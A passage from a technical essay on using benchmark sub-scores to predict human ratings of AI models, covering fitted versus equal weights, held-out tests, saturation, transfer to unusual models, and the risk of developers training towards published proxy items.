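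A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the ratings among the models, reruns the entire procedure and records the score. The p-value is the share of all orderings that score at least as well as the real one. The shuffled runs contain the same selection effects and distributional bias as the real run, so neither can make the real score look falsely impressive. In the search through 160 noise benchmarks, a best correlation of 0.91 would fall in the middle of the shuffled results. The lowest possible p-value is 0.0002 with seven different ratings, which have 5,040 orderings, and 0.04 with four, which have only 24.

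A low p-value shows only that the scores carry some information about the ratings. Parameter count might also give a low p-value. Shuffling also treats the models as interchangeable, which is doubtful when several come from one family.

The most convincing test uses models that did not exist when the researchers fixed the weights. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) describes a strict version for a different prediction problem. The researchers fitted on two model families and tested on a third, and their program saved the predictions with a digital fingerprint before it opened the answer file. For a proxy, a developer could publish predictions for new models before collecting any ratings. Even five independent new models would be informative, because a proxy that was only as accurate as the plain average would be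 closer to the rating on all five only about 3% of the time.

### The limits of seven models

Seven held-out predictions cannot show that large errors are rare. Even if the seven models were a random sample, a proxy that missed the real rating by more than half a point on 35% of models would still have about a 5% chance of landing within half a point on all seven (0.65^7 ≈ 0.049). Seven accurate predictions therefore do not rule out a miss rate of one in three.

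The tests also do not directly evaluate the formula that developers will use, which is fitted to all seven models. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that cross-validation evaluates a method of fitting, not the final model.

However the seven models are split, holding some out cannot show how the proxy handles a combination of strengths that none of them has. If every rated model that is good at maths is also good at chat, the test will never include a model like D. Adding models would help if they had different combinations of strengths, but the proxy would have to predict 29 models in a row without a miss to limit the plausible miss rate to 10%.

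## When do fitted weights beat a plain average?

A plain average gives every benchmark the same weight. If people care much more about some skills than others, equal weights cause an error called bias, which remains however many models people rate. Fitted weights can remove this bias, but they also reflect chance features of the rated models, so a different set of models would give different weights. The resulting error, called variance, shrinks as people rate more models. Fitted weights predict ratings better than a plain average when they remove more bias than they add variance.

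### How many rated models it takes

For ordinary least squares, the break-even point follows from a standard formula. Suppose the sub-scores and ratings are jointly normally distributed, and the new model comes from the same population as the rated ones. Let σ² be the variance in ratings that even the best possible weights leave unexplained. A fit with *p* sub-scores on *n* models then has an average squared error on a new model of

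$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-2}{n-p-2}$$

The plain average needs a small regression too, to convert it to the rating scale, but this has only one predictor. Its unexplained variance is larger, at σ² + *b*², where *b*² is the variance that the best weights would explain and the plain average does not. Comparing the two errors shows that fitted weights win when

$$n > p + 2 + (p-1)\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

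The plain average had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings of the seven voice assistants. If that were its true value, fitted weights would need at least this many rated models to have the lower average error:

| Sub-scores in the fit | Best weights correlate at 0.87 | Best weights correlate at 0.90 | Best weights correlate at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 44 | 19 | 11 |
| 40 | 318 | 127 | 64 |

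Seven models are enough only in the most favourable case, where the researcher chose three sub-scores beforehand and weighting them well brings a large gain. Ridge regression reduces the number of models needed by accepting some bias in return for less variance, but it faces the same trade-off. The researcher also doesn't know *b*² in advance and needs rated models to estimate it.

### The old case for equal weights

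Psychologists debated the choice between fitted and equal weights decades before people began rating AI models. The best-known case for equal weights is Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An "improper" model is one whose weights are chosen without an optimal fit. They may be equal, random or based on someone's intuition.

In one of the examples, the task was to predict how professors would rate 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon from a test score, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. Regression weights fitted on half the students gave 0.38 on the other half, and the admissions committee's judgements gave 0.19.

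The main comparisons between equal and fitted weights in the article are these:

| What the formula predicted | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights have only two independent wins in Dawes's results, and the one at Illinois is small enough to be due to chance. They appear to win three times because Dawes lists the Illinois grades twice, once for each of the two groups of judges who also tried to predict them.

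By contrast, regression easily beat a plain average in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78 patients per predictor. Putting 0.34 and 0.46 into the inequality above gives a break-even point of about 96 patients, and the study had nine times as many.

Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression may need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. By that rule, 40 benchmark tasks would require at least 600 rated models. But the ratio comes from a field where prediction is hard. If the best weights on ten predictors explain 30% of the variance and equal weights explain 26%, the inequality gives 170 observations, or 17 per predictor. Fewer models may be enough where benchmarks predict ratings much better than that.

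Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights predict almost as well as even the true best weights. The proof assumes *k* uncorrelated predictors on a common scale, with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing a true weight with 0.5 reduces the explained variance by the squared difference between the two, which averages 1/48, so the expected loss across all *k* predictors is *k*/48 of the variance in the outcome. The paper prints *k*/96 because the calculation leaves out a factor of two. With three predictors, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variance on average and equal weights about 75%.

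Whether six points of variance are negligible depends on the purpose. Wainer thought situations that call for unequal weights are very rare. Einhorn and Hogarth, whose 1975 work on equal weights the paper draws on, made an exception for samples large enough to show that the true weights differ. The patient data support this exception. A post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), makes a similar point about later work by Dana and Dawes. It describes equal weights as an extreme form of regularization, a family of methods that includes ridge regression. Equal weights don't vary from sample to sample, which helps a lot when data are few and noisy, and much less otherwise.

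Equal weights also require someone to choose predictors that matter and know which direction is good for each, and a benchmark collection may not meet these conditions. Dawes credits experts with this skill and quotes an earlier paper's advice to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Averaging whatever tasks a benchmark happens to contain omits the step of choosing variables.

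The predictors also need a common spread. Even if all scores range from 0 to 1, a task on which models differ by 0.5 will dominate the ranking over one on which they differ by 0.05, despite equal nominal weights. Dividing each sub-score by its standard deviation fixes this. Standard deviations can be computed without human ratings, so all 18 audio models could be included.

### Why most weightings agree about past models

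Fitted weights can only improve on a plain average if they rank models differently, and on correlated benchmarks they hardly do. Take two sub-scores *X* and *Y* on a common scale. Dawes notes that *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 even when *X* and *Y* are unrelated. If *X* and *Y* themselves have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is

$$\frac{4 + 5\times 0.8}{5 + 4\times 0.8} = \frac{8}{8.2} \approx 0.98$$

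With more sub-scores, different weightings produce even more similar totals, as the statistician Wilks showed in 1938. If 40 sub-scores all correlate at 0.5 with one another, two sets of weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 will give totals that correlate at about 0.99. If the sub-scores were unrelated, the totals would correlate at about 0.75.

Real benchmarks can be at least this repetitive. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) looked for the smallest set of datasets that reproduces how often each model beats the others across a whole collection. For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, one of the 58 datasets was enough to reach a correlation of at least 0.95 with the win rates on the full collection. When datasets were chosen at random, it took only 2.3 on average. BigBenchLite, which is more varied, needed 21 of its 74 datasets, so weights can matter more there.

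A footnote in Dawes's article gives a formula that shows what this repetition costs. If *k* standardized sub-scores have an average correlation *r*ᵧ with the ratings and an average correlation *r* with one another, their plain average correlates with the ratings at

$$\frac{k\,r_y}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r}}$$

If forty tasks each correlate at 0.5 with the ratings and at 0.3 with one another, their average correlates at 0.89 with the ratings. If the tasks correlate at 0.8 with one another, that figure drops to 0.56. Equal weights are already the best weights when every task has the same correlation with the ratings and with each of the other tasks, so raising the 0.56 would take a new kind of task rather than a regression.

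Adding more scores to a regression helps little if they carry the same information as the scores already in it. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic metrics for machine translation, summaries, dialogue and image captions with human judgements of the same texts. On average, two automatic metrics ranked 20% of pairs of systems in opposite orders, while an automatic metric and a human criterion did so for 35%. A flexible regression on all the metrics together rarely achieved a Kendall rank correlation above 0.4 with human judgements on held-out data. The regression predicted judgements of individual texts, so a shortage of rows like the one in model-level regressions is an unlikely explanation. These metrics are older than today's benchmarks, but overlapping benchmarks pose the same problem.

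Two weightings that give past models nearly the same scores can still disagree about an unusual model. Suppose a developer trains a model heavily for skill *X*, and it scores two standard deviations above average on *X* and one below on *Y*. With one third of the weight on *X*, its weighted average is 0, the same as a typical model's. With two thirds on *X*, it is 1, which puts the model ahead of about 85% of past models if *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.8. Past data would be little help in choosing between the two weightings, because their totals have a correlation of 0.98. The choice therefore matters most for unusual models, for which past ratings provide little evidence.

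### Evidence from an easier prediction problem

Few studies have enough rated models to test when fitted weights start to beat a plain average. Many more have tried to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a few items, which requires no human ratings. The simple method averages the model's scores on those items. The fitted method runs a regression on "source models", which have already answered every item, and applies the resulting weights to the new model's answers.

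Gan and colleagues compared fitted weights with a plain average before they collected any ratings. They split their 18 audio models into 12 source models and 6 test models, drew items at random so that each task had an equal expected share, and repeated this 300 times. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and full scores on the test models. For the last column, they tried 1,000 random subsets, fitted a ridge regression on each using nine source models, and kept the subset that did best on the other three source models.

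| Items | Plain mean | Ridge regression | Best of 1,000 subsets, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.544 | 0.619 |
| 20 | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.676 |
| 30 | 0.784 | 0.719 | 0.734 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.940 | 0.937 |

Ridge regression did worse than the plain mean at every subset size. It needed 119 items to reach a correlation of 0.90, while the plain mean needed 83. Searching through 1,000 subsets helped only when the subsets had ten items. Gan and colleagues suggest that the regressions overfitted the source models despite the penalty.

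Choosing items well without fitting weights worked much better. With 50 items, the grouping method that the researchers later used for their final subsets reached 0.934. It used the source models' scores to form the groups but did not fit weights to the target, which is close to what Dawes recommended.

Results from Bowyer and colleagues suggest that fitting becomes clearly worthwhile somewhere between 15 and 30 source models. They tested 15, 30 and 50 source models on benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. With 30 or 50, their best regression had both the lowest errors and the most accurate rankings. With 15, their item-selection methods struggled. When source models are too few to identify informative items, they recommend getting low errors with gp-IRT, which is not a plain average either, because it estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model.

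The gain at 30 is substantial. On seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using a tenth of the items, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 3.54 for the mean of random items and 1.93 for the best regression, which used the scores of selected items and the products of pairs of those scores. Ordinary ridge regression on the same selected items had an error of 2.22. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 11.5% with the plain mean to 8% with the best regression. Some of this gain comes from selecting better items, but selection alone does not explain it, because a method that combined representative items with preset weights had an error of 4.88, worse than the mean of random items.

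These results depended on the source models resembling the test models. Bowyer and colleagues chose source models that evenly covered the whole range of scores, which a developer with only a handful of rated models can rarely do. When they drew the 30 source models from the weaker half and tested on the strongest 30%, the best regression's error rose to 11.36, while the plain mean's was 3.82. The regression put 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, twice as many as the plain mean did.

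The number of rows needed also depends on how much information each score carries. On four programming benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues scored each problem by the chance of solving it within a given number of attempts, estimated from 128 attempts. Ridge regression improved on preset weights with only 15 source rows, from models that each ran at up to three settings. A success rate separates models more finely than a single right or wrong answer, so each row gives the regression more information.

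*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that with only ten source models, averaging them works better than weighting them. For each new model, the paper fits a regression with items as rows, then uses the ten source models' results on the remaining items to predict which of those the new model will get right. The weighted version has a column for each source model, while the averaged version has a single column, the share of the ten that got the item right.

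With ten items to fit on, the single column gave a rank correlation of 0.642 between predicted and true scores, compared with 0.567 for the ten separate columns. Its average error was slightly worse, at 0.084 compared with 0.081. Zhang and colleagues label these figures as averages over five benchmarks, but the single-column figures match their results for one of the five, SEED-Bench-2-Plus, so they may describe that benchmark alone. Zhang and colleagues also report better rankings from the single column with more items.

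### Why the threshold may differ for human ratings

A full benchmark score is unusually easy to predict from its own items because it is their average. If a model has answered every item, a linear formula with known positive weights gives the score exactly. For a new model, the only uncertainty comes from the items it has not answered.

Two other things add unexplained variance to human ratings. One is chance in which conversations were chosen. For the voice assistants, this accounts for roughly 5% of the variance between the seven ratings. The other, probably larger here, is everything people notice that no benchmark item measures, such as tone or long-windedness. Both raise σ² in the inequality, so fitting needs more rated models.

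However, fitted weights could beat a plain average with fewer models when the plain average is more biased. In Gan and colleagues' selection experiment, the target was itself a plain average over tasks, so there was almost no bias for fitted weights to remove. People's priorities may be far from a benchmark's, which would make *b*² large. This may be why the regression on 100 selected items, fitted on only five models, ranked held-out voice assistants slightly better than unfitted scores did. The range of 15 to 30 models is therefore a rough guide for human ratings, and could be too high or too low.

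### Middle courses

The simplest compromise between fitting 40 weights and using a plain average is to reduce the number of predictors before looking at the ratings. A researcher could average the 40 voice tasks into three scores, such as understanding speech, quality of answers and tool use. According to the table at the start of this section, three predictors require 7 to 20 rated models instead of 64 to 318.

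Wainer advises dropping any predictor whose direction is unclear. This rule would probably have excluded the speaker-age test from Li and colleagues' regression. The choice of predictors has to be based on knowledge of what users do, because picking the three groups that best match the ratings brings back the selection problem from the previous section.

A second compromise keeps all the sub-scores but penalizes differences between their weights. It pulls the weights towards their own average, where ordinary ridge regression pulls them towards zero:

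$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left(y_m - b - \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j x_{m,j}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} (w_j - \bar{w})^2$$

Lambda sets the strength of the penalty on unequal weights. If it is very large, the predicted rating is a linear function of the plain average. A smaller lambda lets the weights differ where there is enough evidence in the ratings. The penalty in effect assumes that all the sub-scores matter about equally until the data suggest otherwise, which suits benchmarks better than assuming that their weights are centered on zero.

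In the maths and chat example, equal weights of 0.025 fit models A, B and C exactly and carry no penalty, so the prediction for model D is 4.5 for any lambda. The ordinary ridge prediction instead moves towards the average rating as lambda increases. The new penalty is just as stable as ordinary ridge. When B's chat score is 61 and its rating changes from 3.5 to 3.6, the prediction for D moves from 4.49 to 4.52 with lambda at 100, while the least-squares prediction drops by four points.

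A third option is to fit the regression with non-negative weights, after reversing any sub-score on which lower is better. This rules out the formula with −0.05 on maths and 0.10 on chat, which implies that people dislike a model for being good at maths. Wainer treats a negative weight as a warning to check the variable's direction, but notes that it may be real if it persists. A negative weight can be valid when one predictor corrects for a flaw in another, but seven ratings are unlikely to be enough to show that.

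Requiring non-negative weights gives little protection by itself. In the same test, non-negative least squares puts all the weight on maths when B's rating is 3.5 and all of it on chat when B's rating is 3.6, so the prediction for D still falls from 5.5 to about 3.5. Adding the penalty towards equal weights avoids this jump. With very few rated models, a large lambda fixed in advance is probably safer than one chosen by cross-validation, because a single model can change which lambda is selected.

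## Do weights fitted on past models hold for new ones?

Fitted weights describe how benchmark scores relate to human ratings among models that people have already rated. A new model may be stronger than all of those, it may combine skills differently, or its developer may have trained it to do well on the weighted items. The first case has the best evidence, because researchers can imitate it by fitting weights on the weaker half of a leaderboard and testing them on the top models.

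### Models stronger than any rated one

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. The methods had full results for the source models, but answers to only 50 items from each target model, whose score they predicted. In one set of trials, the source and target models were drawn at random from the same pool. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the targets were the best 30%.

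The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods, with 50 and with 200 items:

| Method | Same pool, 50 items | Same pool, 200 items | Best models, 50 items | Best models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Ridge, best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
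| Lasso | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

When old and new models came from the same pool, ridge regression on 50 random items had 37% less error than the plain average, averaged over the benchmarks. When the new models were the best ones, its error was about three times the plain average's. Of the ten alternatives tested, only a bias-corrected estimator had a lower error than the plain average on the best models, at 4.0. Bowyer and colleagues' more recent regression failed in the same way as ridge regression when they fitted it on weaker models.

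On the best models, increasing the number of items from 50 to 200 cut the plain average's error by more than half but the regression's by less than a fifth. Most of the regression's error must therefore come from the weights rather than from which items happened to be chosen.

One likely cause is that ridge regression gives zero weight to any item that every source model fails. The column for that item is all zeros, so a nonzero weight would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Suppose that every source model fails the same 30 of 100 items, and a new model solves 20 of them. Solving those 20 raises the new model's plain average by 20 points but doesn't change the regression's prediction.

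Ridge regression also pulls predictions towards the average of the source models. This makes sense within the pool, because a very high score on 50 items is often partly luck. If the source models' true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and chance in a 50-item test adds a standard deviation of about 7, the best estimate of a model's true score is only two thirds of the way from 50 to its test score. For a new model with a true score of 80, the same rule gives an estimate of 70 on average.

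Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each method depends on the target resembling the source models. For two models with accuracies *p* and *q*, they take the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and correct it for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

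Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A target's similarity is its average over all the source models. Zhang and colleagues compared this average with each method's error. They first divided the error by the standard deviation of the target's item scores, so that models with very high or very low accuracy would not look easy to predict. For ridge regression on random items, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, so less similar models tended to have larger errors. The plain average showed no such pattern. A correlation of −0.2 is weak, so similarity alone would be a poor guide to the error for any single model.

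According to the paper, the plain average beats all the other methods if it uses twice as many items. The paper's average results don't quite support this, since within the pool the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.3 and ridge regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9. But doubling the items also helps with strong models, while ridge regression does not.

### What carries over to human ratings

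The target in these tests was itself an average of items, so a random sample of items gives an unbiased estimate of it for any model, however strong. A human rating predicted from the plain average can be biased, because the relationship between the two may not stay linear beyond the last rated model.

The regression's weakness carries over because it depends on the sub-scores, not on what the regression predicts. If all seven rated voice assistants failed an item, a ridge regression on their ratings gives that item no weight, even if solving it is what would make people prefer an eighth assistant. The sizes of the errors probably don't carry over, because Zhang and colleagues fitted on at least 42 models and their target was easier to predict.

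The voice assistants allow a small test of the unweighted benchmark average. A line fitted to the four assistants with the lowest averages predicts ratings of 4.69 for GPT-4o-audio-preview, 4.69 for Qwen3-Omni and 4.79 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. People rated them 4.98, 4.21 and 4.66. The average error is 0.30 points, compared with 0.74 for guessing the weaker four's mean rating for each. This is encouraging but partly luck, because the line's slope is uncertain, at 7.3 rating points per unit of benchmark score with a standard error of 3.5.

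### When scores reach the top

A benchmark is saturated when new models all score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If two models get 97 and 98 of 100 items right, a different set of items could easily reverse their order. In a regression, the saturated benchmark adds nearly the same amount to every new model's predicted rating. The predicted differences between new models then come from the other sub-scores, whose weights may have been estimated from very little evidence.

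Saturation also bends the relation between scores and ratings. Suppose that each generation of models triples the odds of a right answer, and that people's average rating rises by half a point each time. A developer fits a line to the first three generations:

| Generation | Benchmark score | Human rating | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3.0 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 75 | 3.5 | 3.58 |
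| 3 | 90 | 4.0 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 96.4 | 4.5 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 5.0 | 4.16 |

The line fits the rated models to within 0.1 points but misses the fifth generation by more than 0.8. It can't predict a rating above 4.2 because no model can score above 100.

Converting each score *p*, as a fraction, to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), would straighten the line in this example, since each tripling of the odds adds the same amount to the log-odds. The conversion works badly for scores near 100%. On a 100-item test, going from 98 to 99 right answers raises the log-odds by 0.70, almost two thirds of a generation's progress, and one error in the answer key can cause that change. Harder items are a better remedy, but they can't be weighted until the rated models have been tested on them.

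### Systems with a different mix of skills

Weights can also fail on a new system that is no stronger than the old ones, and researchers on spoken dialogue systems met this problem long before chatbots. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed predicting user satisfaction from how well a system completes its task and what the conversation costs the user:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

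κ (kappa) measures task success. For a train timetable service, it is the share of details, such as departure city and time, that the system and the user exchanged correctly, adjusted for chance agreement. The *c*'s are costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. The function *N* subtracts a measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable. The weights are fitted to users' satisfaction scores by linear regression. Each conversation is one row, so PARADISE has many more rows than a regression with one row per model, but they may come from only one or two systems.

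Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 conversations with two timetable systems. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of −0.78, and explained 92% of the variance in satisfaction. It dropped the total number of utterances, partly because that number had a correlation of 0.91 with repairs. The omission is harmless if conversations run long because of misunderstandings, but the fitted weights would not penalize a new system that understands everything and talks too much.

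Walker and colleagues advised caution about carrying a fitted formula over to other systems or tasks, and three of them later tested how far one would carry. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, used 544 conversations with three systems: ELVIS for email, ANNIE for voice dialling and messages, and TOOT for train times. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, give the results:

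| Fitted on | R-squared in the fit | Tested on | R-squared in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all conversations | 0.47 | The other 10% | 0.50 |
| 90% of ELVIS conversations | 0.42 | TOOT | 0.55 |
| 90% of ELVIS conversations | 0.42 | ANNIE | 0.36 |
| Novice users | 0.47 | Expert users of ANNIE | 0.04 |

The formula for the email system worked even better on train times than on email, and only a little worse on voice dialling. Walker, Kamm and Litman concluded that their models generalize well across the three systems. But the models do not generalize to experienced users, for whom the formula explained almost nothing. The test of transfer also covered only three systems, regardless of the number of conversations, and all three were built for narrow tasks.

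Later results were less favourable. Möller (2005), in *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems*, found that changing either the users or the system's configuration significantly affected the accuracy of predictions. Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010), in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, reviewed the conflicting evidence and ran a test on 441 conversations from three collections, which covered transport, restaurant and smart-home systems. They fitted two kinds of classifier on only the 45 transport calls, and the predictions correlated with users' judgements across all three collections at −0.24 for one and 0.32 for the other. Fitting on all three collections raised the correlations to 0.42 and 0.46, which the researchers still considered too low for practical use.

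Fitted weights can fail on a new system partly because users care about different things depending on what is going wrong. Engelbrecht, Kühnel and Möller (2008), in *Weighting the Coefficients in PARADISE Models to Increase Their Generalizability*, compared conversations with different numbers of understanding errors and found that the weights change with a system's main problems. So no single set of weights can suit both a system that often misunderstands users and one that rarely does.

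A regression fitted to the seven voice assistants in Gan and colleagues' study may have the same problem. Few participants complained about speech recognition, so it probably explains little of the difference between the assistants' ratings. The regression could therefore give recognition a small weight and then predict a good rating for a new assistant that constantly mishears users. GPT-4o-audio-preview drew the most complaints about slow responses, from 39% of its dissatisfied users, but had the highest overall rating. Gan and colleagues conclude that users tolerate delays for quality, but with only seven data points, a regression could give delay a positive weight, as if users preferred slower assistants.

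A fitted formula can be useful for predicting average ratings even when it predicts ratings of single conversations poorly. In *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, Engelbrecht and Möller (2007) predicted each user's judgements from a formula fitted on the other users. R-squared fell from 0.58 to 0.20 in one experiment and from 0.47 to 0.24 in the other. Yet the average predictions for each version of a system followed the real averages fairly closely. In the first experiment, both averages dropped quickly once the system recognized fewer than about 73% of words. In the second, both fell sharply when a synthetic voice replaced a recorded one, although the formula did not capture the difference between the recorded speakers.

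Averaging helps because differences between individual users cancel out. But the users left out of the fit had tried the same model versions as the users included in it, so these experiments test the formula on new people, not on new models. If the weights were wrong for a new model, they would shift the predicted ratings of all its conversations in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the error.

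### Training towards the score

A benchmark item may predict ratings only because better models in the past tended to answer it correctly. If a developer trains a model on that item, the model gets it right without being better in other ways, so the item no longer predicts that model's rating.

Gan and colleagues published the items and weights of their HUMANS subsets. They warn that models could overfit to the items and score higher without improving in real use, and they advise against relying on the benchmark alone for deployment decisions.

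Short tests make a proxy easier to run, but also easier to inflate. Across the seven voice assistants, the rating rises by about 6.6 points per unit of the plain average. On a test of 100 equally weighted items, each item therefore adds about 0.066 rating points. Memorizing six answers would add about 0.4 points, more than the gap between the two highest-rated assistants. On the full benchmark, memorizing six answers in a 500-item task would add about 0.002 points.

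Fitted weights add to the problem because they are unequal, so anyone who can see them knows which answers to train a model on first. Ridge regression can also give an item a negative weight if lower-rated models happened to do better on it. A developer could then raise a model's predicted rating by making it fail that item.

The prediction can become too high even if nobody trains on the items. Suppose a developer builds 50 variants of a model and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. The variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the prediction errors are independent of them and have the same standard deviation. On average, the winner's predicted rating will be about 0.32 points above the variants' mean, but its true rating will be only about 0.16 points above it. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because the developer selected for error as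 well as quality. Training that rewards a higher predicted rating applies the same pressure thousands of times. Developers can also tune models to please the raters themselves, such as Arena's voters, but that changes the ratings and not the weights.

Video compression has a well-documented parallel to fitting benchmark scores to human ratings, with videos in place of AI models. VMAF is a measure of picture quality that Netflix developed with university partners. Netflix's *VMAF v1* explains that VMAF combines several simpler measures through a regression trained on viewers' ratings, and that it has become a de facto standard for judging and tuning video encoders, the programs that compress video.

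Encoders could raise their VMAF scores by processing the picture before compressing it. The widely used encoder libaom has a setting, tune=vmaf, that does this largely by sharpening each frame. According to the video software company Fora Soft, Netflix measured scores of about 105 with the setting on and 95.1 with ordinary encoding. A score above 100 makes no sense as a measure of closeness to the original. Anyone comparing two encoders by VMAF could have mistaken the ten-point difference for better compression.

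The weakness came from the inputs to the regression. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* explains that at least two of these simpler measures, VIF and DLM, react too strongly to enhancement. Netflix released a version called "no enhancement gain", which limits how much either measure can rise when a picture has more contrast than the original. This mode is on by default in the new version of VMAF, announced in 2026, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement.

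Some viewers may prefer a slightly sharper picture, and the corrected score ignores that preference. Netflix could accept this because people who compare encoders want to know how well each one compresses. Chatbot developers would find it harder to decide what a corrected score should ignore. Longer answers and a friendlier tone can raise a score without adding substance, but they can also be what a user wants.

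### Checks before trusting a prediction

Some of these failures give a warning that a developer can compute from the sub-scores alone, before anyone rates the new model.

The simplest check is how far the new model lies from the rated ones. For a line fitted to the plain average *x*, the standard error of a prediction is

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_m (x_m - \bar{x})^2}}$$

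where *s* is the typical size of the line's misses. For the seven voice assistants, *s* is about 0.33 points. A new assistant with an average benchmark score of 0.51 would get a predicted rating of 4.2, with a 95% interval of 0.9 points either way. One that scored 0.70, well above the current maximum of 0.589, would get 5.4, give or take 1.25. That interval runs past the top of the six-point scale, and it still assumes that the line stays straight.

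With several sub-scores, the direction of the difference matters as well as its size. A developer can compute how much of a model's profile lies outside the directions in which the rated models differ, which is the part that ridge regression ignores. After subtracting the rated models' averages from the new model's sub-scores, the share outside those directions is

$$u = \frac{\lVert x - Px \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

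where *Px* is the closest point to *x* that a weighted sum of the rated models' centred score vectors can reach. A value of 0 means that the rated models cover the whole profile, and a value near 1 means that they cover almost none of it.

The next check looks for disagreement between weightings that fit the rated models equally well. One can search for the lowest and highest predictions for the new model among all formulas that meet two conditions:

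$$\left|\,y_m - b - \sum_j w_j x_{m,j}\right| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every rated model } m, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The tolerance ε should be about as large as the errors in the ratings. Standard linear programming software finds both extremes quickly, even with thousands of items. Without the limit on negative weights, the range would be infinite for any model with a part outside the covered directions.

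The earlier maths and chat example, in which models A, B and C rise in step on both scores, shows why a developer needs all of these checks. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, three new models give these results:

| New model | Maths | Chat | Distance from the average, relative to C | Share outside | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update of B | 51 | 61 | 0.1 | 0% | 3.45–3.65 |
| Stronger all-rounder | 70 | 80 | 2.0 | 0% | 4.3–4.7 |
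| D | 90 | 60 | 2.8 | 50% | 3.4–5.9 |

The formulas' predictions for D differ by 2.5 points, so they are close to worthless. The formulas nearly agree on the stronger all-rounder, but only because they are all linear. If the benchmark is close to saturation, they will all be wrong, and the only warning will be that model's distance from the past models.

With thousands of items and seven rated models, almost any new model will have a large share outside the covered directions, so a developer needs other models' shares for comparison. The developer can hold out each rated model in turn and compute its share outside the directions covered by the other six. The calculation needs no ratings, so Gan and colleagues' eleven unrated models can serve as further examples. A new model whose share is much larger than all of these is unusual even compared with a varied collection of models.

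These calculations can't reliably detect a model that its developer trained towards the score, because such a model can have an ordinary profile. To detect one, the evaluator needs unpublished items of the same kind as the published ones. If the new model does clearly worse on the unpublished items, while the rated models do about equally well on both sets, its score on the published items probably overstates its quality. The comparison fails if the developer has trained the model on that general type of item, because the model will then do well on both sets even if users notice no improvement.

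## How can the human ratings themselves mislead the fit?

Human ratings can be affected by luck when they come from only a few conversations, by raters' preference for long answers, and by a developer's choice of which version to submit. A regression fitted to the ratings learns these effects too, and a test on held-out models doesn't correct for them because it treats those models' human ratings as the right answers.

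### Chance in the ratings

Even a perfect measure of user satisfaction would not match the ratings exactly, because each rating comes from a limited number of conversations. The standard formula for this loss of correlation, called attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here ρ_y is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models. The other ρ is the reliability of the benchmark scores.

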